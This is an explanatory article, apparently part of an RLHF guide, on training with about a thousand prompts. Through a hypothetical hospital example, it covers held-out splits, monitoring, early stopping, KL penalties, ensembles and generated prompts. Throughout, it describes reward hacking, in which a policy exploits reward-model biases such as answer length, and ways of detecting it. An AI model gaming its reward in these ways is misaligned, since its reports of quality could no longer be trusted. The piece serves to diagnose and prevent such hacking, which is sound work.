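With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and one of the two training collections, the method averaged 50.3% over five runs, compared with 47.7% to 48.9% for three rival methods. In a single-run comparison, drawing prompts uniformly instead lowered the average from 50.9% to 48.9%. Choosing prompts to suit the target seems to help modestly.

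Zhang and colleagues also used embeddings and difficulty to measure how far each training collection was from each benchmark. If mismatch were the main problem, the method should have helped most where the distance was greatest. The correlation between distance and gain was 0.76 for one model but 0.48 and 0.08 for the others, over only twelve pairs of datasets. Distance between embeddings is therefore an unreliable guide to how much a better match would help.

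Another comparison suggests that training on problems that closely match the benchmarks can't make up for having very few of them. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only on the problems set aside from the benchmarks, including 50 from MATH500 and 3 from AIME 2024, it averaged 39.3%. Training on a large collection with those problems added gave averages as high as 50.4%. The small set was at a further disadvantage if the same problems were also used to choose which version of the model to report, because that would favour overfitted versions.

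The target sample doesn't have to be perfectly representative. Filling 70% of a benchmark's sample with hard problems, easy problems or problems from one branch of mathematics changed accuracy on that benchmark by less than a point. A rough sample of real patient questions could therefore be enough to guide the hospital's choice of training prompts. With a learned reward, though, people or an independent scorer would have to judge the answers to that sample.

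### What this means for a set of a thousand

The number of different requests matters more than the number of prompts. A team with many near-duplicate prompts will usually gain more from adding 50 new requests than from adding 500 rewordings of existing ones. The new requests are most useful if people also label answers to them, because the reward model benefits more clearly from additional prompts than the policy does.

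How much variety a set needs depends on what the policy will be used for. If the hospital's assistant will only answer questions about one operation, a thousand questions about that operation are a suitable set, as long as they differ in length, difficulty and the patient's circumstances. Adding unrelated subjects could dilute the set, as may have happened with Ivison and colleagues' mixed prompts. A team building a general assistant instead risks including too many prompts of one kind. In the MuseD experiment, adding thousands of logic puzzles improved performance on new puzzles but lowered the average on other reasoning tests.

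For a general assistant, a thousand prompts also have to cover many kinds of task, and covering more kinds makes the reward signal for each one less reliable. If the prompts are divided equally among 50 kinds, each gets 20. The reward model's errors on a habit that applies to every task are still averaged over a thousand prompts, but its errors on a habit that applies to a single task are averaged over only 20. The typical error in that smaller average is 0.22, so the reward model has about a one-in-three chance of favouring a task-specific habit that lowers quality by 0.1.

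ByteDance's selection method doesn't scale down well, because the lowest-scoring 10% of a thousand prompts is only a hundred. ByteDance's researchers kept their original million prompts and used the method to decide what to add. A small team could likewise use it to choose new prompts from a public collection. For existing prompts with high scores, the team could read the answers instead of deleting nine-tenths of the set.

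Most of these results come from much larger sets. Hou and colleagues used 11,000 questions for their reward models and more than 200,000 prompts for their policy, Kirk and colleagues used about 120,000 posts, and ByteDance used at least a million prompts. The closest in size are the 616 problems chosen by clustering, which had checked answers, and the 1,375 questions used to train a reward model that Hou and colleagues tested by having it choose among finished answers. Neither set was used to train a policy against a learned reward, so the advice for a thousand prompts is partly extrapolation.

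## Splitting, monitoring and stopping a run on few prompts

Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples goes ahead with its thousand surgical questions. Splitting them between the reward model and the policy would leave both short, so the hospital trains both on the same 900 and holds out 100. It has to choose those 100 well and notice when the policy stops improving.

### Choosing the held-out prompts

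Choosing the held-out questions at random works badly if some questions are paraphrases of others. "When can I drive again?" and "How soon after the operation is driving safe?" are the same request. If the hospital holds out 100 questions at random and one of them has a single paraphrase in the collection, there is a 90% chance that the paraphrase is in the training set. A policy that memorised the answer to the paraphrase would also do well on the held-out version, so the test would not reveal the overfitting.

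The hospital should therefore remove near-duplicates first. A thousand questions make about half a million pairs, and a computer can compare their embeddings quickly. Someone should read the most similar pairs before deleting anything, because "Can I eat before the operation?" and "Can I eat after the operation?" look alike but need different answers.

Next, the hospital groups the related questions that remain and assigns each group entirely to training or to testing. All questions about driving go together, as do all questions from one patient, because patients tend to repeat the same details and phrases. The groups should be narrow, because if the hospital held out every question about pain relief, a poor result might only mean that the policy had never been trained on that subject. After the split, useful rewordings can go back into the training set if their group was assigned to it.

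The 100 held-out questions must stay out of supervised fine-tuning, reward-model training and policy training. Labellers can still rank answers to these questions to test the reward model.

Ready-made splits keep prompts separate only if every training stage follows them. AlpacaFarm divides its 52,000 prompts into separate parts for each stage. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) used these prompts but trained its reward models on 46,000 of them. If its policy answered the 20,000 prompts meant for policy training, the reward models had already trained on at least 14,000 of those.

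### What to record

With 128 prompts a step and 16 answers to each, twenty epochs on 900 prompts take about 141 steps and produce 288,000 answers. The hospital saves a checkpoint (a copy of the policy's weights) before training and after every epoch. At each of the 21 checkpoints, the policy writes four answers to each held-out question and to each of 100 fixed training questions. These evaluations add 16,800 answers, about 6% of the number produced in training.

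The reward model scores both sets of answers. From each average, the hospital should subtract the starting model's average on the same questions, because the pairwise loss leaves an arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt. A higher raw average on the training questions might reflect only those constants.

An independent scorer also judges both sets. This could be a language model that compares each answer with the starting model's answer, using criteria written by the surgeons. It may share the reward model's bias toward long or polite answers, so the surgeons should judge some pairs themselves at a few checkpoints. With 100 judgements, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 5 points, so a drop of 3 points could easily be chance.

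The hospital also records the KL divergence, but the average over prompts can hide memorisation. If the policy learns to give one fixed answer to the Lisbon question, and the starting model would have written that answer with probability e⁻⁶⁰, the divergence on that prompt is 60. This adds only 0.07 to the average over 900 prompts, so the hospital should also record the largest values. Its figures may not be comparable with published ones, because methods of estimating divergence differ. Coste and colleagues, for example, average half the squared log ratio, because the plain average of log ratios is noisy and can come out negative.

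Answer length is easy to count. The hospital can measure variety by how much the embeddings of the four answers to the same question differ.

Averaging scores separately for each kind of prompt is also useful. Bai and colleagues tracked an early policy's held-out scores for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the reward model's comparison data, while the helpfulness scores were still well within the range. They concluded that they had overoptimised harmlessness and undertrained helpfulness, a problem that a single average would have hidden. They partly corrected it by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts. A team that reuses prompts can make a similar check by comparing each new answer's score with the scores of the labelled answers to the same prompt.

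### Telling overfitting from overoptimisation

The numbers in this table are invented to show three ways the same run could develop after epoch 5. The scores are gains over the starting model, with both scorers on the same scale. The last three columns are for training questions.

| | Reward, training | Reward, held-out | Independent score, training | Independent score, held-out | KL | Words | Variety |
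|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 15 | 180 | 0.30 |
| Epoch 20, run A | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 60 | 190 | 0.12 |
| Epoch 20, run B | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 60 | 340 | 0.22 |
| Epoch 20, run C | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60 | 200 | 0.12 |

Run A is overfitting. The answers to the training questions really have improved, but the improvement has not carried over to the held-out questions.

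Run B shows overoptimisation through a shared error. Both rewards keep rising while both independent scores fall, and the much longer answers suggest that the policy has exploited a bias towards length.

Run C looks like overfitting from the rewards alone, but its answers to the training questions have become worse. The policy has exploited reward errors specific to those questions, such as the undeserved point for tram 28.

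The reward model's score on held-out prompts can't detect the problem in run B, because the prompts are new but the scorer isn't. Let Δq be the real gain in quality, s the extra reward from errors that affect every prompt, and u the extra reward from errors on particular training prompts. Then

$$\Delta R_{\text{train}} = \Delta q_{\text{train}} + s + u, \qquad \Delta R_{\text{held-out}} = \Delta q_{\text{held-out}} + s$$

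The held-out score has no u because the policy did not train on the held-out prompts, so the errors on individual prompts should roughly cancel. Subtracting it from the training score removes s, however large s is, and leaves the difference in real quality plus u. This gap can't distinguish run A from run C either, so the independent scorer has to judge answers to the training prompts too.

More policy prompts or fewer epochs should help in runs A and C, but run B needs a better reward model or an earlier stop.

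Real results will be less clear than these. If gains vary between questions with a standard deviation of 1, the average over 100 questions has a standard error of 0.10, and the difference between the training and held-out averages has a standard error of 0.14. The hospital should therefore not read much into a gap of 0.1 or 0.2. Averages can also miss problems among the highest scores. Wolf and colleagues compared whole distributions of scores and found that those from the reward model and the gold model moved apart at high KL divergence, in ways the averages did not show.

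### Early stopping and the KL penalty

The hospital can end the run once the independent score on held-out questions has stayed below its best value for three checkpoints, then go back to the best checkpoint. Waiting for three checkpoints makes a chance dip less likely to end the run. The delay doesn't harm the released policy, because the best checkpoint is still saved.

The best checkpoint will look somewhat better than it is. If all 21 were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest score would on average be 0.19 too high. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so the real bias should be smaller, but the final test still needs questions that played no part in the choice. A hospital can use questions that patients sent in after the run began. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) likewise chose checkpoints with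 470 held-out examples and reported results on separate benchmarks.

Some recent evidence supports stopping early. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes training Llama 2 7B against an ordinary reward model and stopping when an automatic detector found signs of reward hacking. GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to one trained with a KL penalty. The paper attributes this to the penalty limiting how much the policy could improve.

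*EvalStop* (2026) proposes stopping runs when their scores on separate evaluations get worse. In simulations of healthy and reward-hacking runs, 98% of the runs it stopped were hacking, and it stopped only 1.5% of the healthy ones. Simpler rules either stopped far too many healthy runs or caught only about half as many hacking runs. But the simulations may have had clearer evaluation scores than a hospital can get from 100 questions, and the method still needs testing on real training runs.

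A KL penalty works throughout training and needs an independent scorer only to choose its strength. A strong penalty can limit how much the policy improves. With a single reward model trained on noisy labels, Coste and colleagues had to set the penalty coefficient β to 0.2, ten times the InstructGPT setting, to eliminate overoptimisation, and the policy ended up significantly worse than it could have been.

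It is unclear whether the penalty does anything that early stopping doesn't. Lambert writes in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence, though the policy may need more steps to reach it. Gao and colleagues found instead that the gold reward depended only on the divergence reached, so the penalty acted much like stopping early. In either case, the penalty restricts good changes as well as bad ones. All three runs in the invented table end with a divergence of 60, although only run A has improved its answers to the training questions.

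No study seems to have directly tested either remedy on a policy trained on about a thousand prompts with a learned reward. Early stopping should carry over best, because it relies on measured quality rather than a setting tuned on a larger set of prompts.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. If only one of them has a particular fault, the others can stop the policy from profiting by it. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores. The simplest is the average. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

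$$R = \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_k) - \lambda\,\mathrm{var}(R_1,\dots,R_k)$$

The next table applies these rules to invented scores from five reward models, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound itinerary | 1.3 from all five | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Poor itinerary with tram 28, overrated by one model | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
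| Poor itinerary with tram 28, overrated by all | 4 from all five | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

When only one of the five models overrates the tram, averaging still ranks the poor itinerary higher, but the other two rules rank the sound one higher. None of the three rules corrects the error when all five models overrate the tram.

Coste and colleagues tested these rules with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, mostly against 44-million-parameter reward models. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons, and in some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data, but with different random starting weights in the output layer and a different order of examples.

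With the noisy labels, choosing the best of up to 12,500 answers with an ensemble gave a final gold score about 75% higher than choosing with a single reward model. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious rules did not. In PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large. Four or five reward models worked better than three.

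This is good evidence that ensembles can help when labels are noisy, but each reward model had 46,000 prompts. Five models trained for several epochs on the same 900 prompts and labels could all memorise tram 28. Giving each model different prompts would make their errors less alike, but each model would have even fewer to learn from.

Adding more models can't remove an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the models' scores can't reveal the error either. If all five models overrate an answer by one point, their scores are the same as if the answer were one point better. Only outside evidence, such as a surgeon's judgement, can distinguish the two cases.

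The formula for the value of reworded prompts also applies to ensembles. If the errors of five models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them is only as good as averaging 1.7 independent models. In one test by Afrin and Shihab, four models were as good as about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned scorer, and any mistake by that scorer looks like an error the whole ensemble shares.

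They also used five models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Averaging the five scores raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over a single model. Using the lowest score or applying the disagreement penalty gave just one more correct choice than averaging, either way. These more cautious rules may matter more under the much heavier optimisation in the experiments by Coste and colleagues.

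The closest test to RLHF on a thousand prompts is the iterated RLHF by Wolf and colleagues, though only their reward models were limited to 1,000 instructions a round. Combining the reward models from successive rounds helped little at 70 million parameters, but at 160 million, using their average or lowest score improved results substantially. By the fourth round, both methods came close to the results of a single reward model trained on all the comparisons. Each reward model in those ensembles had learned from a different policy's answers, an advantage the hospital's ensemble would lack.

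*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an alternative that estimates uncertainty from the internal representations of a single reward model, which takes less compute than running five models on every rollout. However, a single model can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low.

### Model-generated prompts

The hospital could also have a language model write more questions. With 2,700 generated questions added to its 900, five epochs would give the policy as many visits as twenty epochs on the original set. Each prompt would get 80 rollouts instead of 320, so the policy would have less chance to find errors specific to one prompt.

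In 2022, Bai and colleagues generated prompts by showing a large language model about ten good human queries and having it continue the list. They found that RLHF needed roughly as many samples to make the same progress on these prompts as on prompts from crowdworkers. They combined the two sets for variety, but each was more than a hundred times larger than the hospital's.

Yu and colleagues tested generated prompts starting from 893 difficult human-written questions, though they trained on questions with checked answers. A language model studied examples from this set, then wrote and solved new questions. It then solved each new question several more times, and the researchers kept only those where its most common answer matched its first answer. Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy on four maths and science tests was 36.1% before training, 44.6% after 40 epochs on the human questions and 54.2%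 after 40 epochs on 893 generated ones.

The generated questions may have worked better because the agreement filter removed ones that were too hard for the model, whereas the human questions had been chosen to be challenging. Increasing the generated set to 10,000 raised the average to 58.7%, but if that run also lasted 40 epochs, it had about eleven times as much training.

For training with a learned reward, they used about 4,000 human prompts as examples and generated 5,000 new ones. The table gives average scores on two chat benchmarks that use language models as judges. In online DPO, the policy generates new answers to learn from as it trains.

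| Prompts | Ordinary DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 46.8 | 63.1 |
| Human, filtered | 50.7 | Not reported |
| Generated | 53.9 | Not reported |
| Generated, filtered | 54.7 | 67.1 |

Generated prompts did better in each comparison, but only the generated prompts were filtered in the online one, so that result can't separate the effect of generating prompts from the effect of filtering them. The filter favoured prompts whose worst answer still got a high reward, which is nearly the opposite of ByteDance's preference for low-scoring prompts. It also used the same reward model that chose the training pairs, so it may have kept prompts whose answers the model overrates.

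Generated prompts can also be repetitive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a paper version of the RLHF Book, links model collapse mostly to training on unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model. It says mixing in human data, removing duplicates and filtering for quality largely avoid the problem.

The hospital must generate its questions after the split and only from the training groups, or paraphrases of the held-out questions could get into training. Staff should read a sample, since a language model may write tidier questions than worried patients do. The reward model will not have trained on the new questions, but its shared errors will also affect them. Published tests don't yet show whether generating prompts from only 900 examples improves a policy trained on a learned reward. The hospital should therefore also train a policy on the original 900 alone, for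 the same number of steps, and compare both policies on the real held-out questions.
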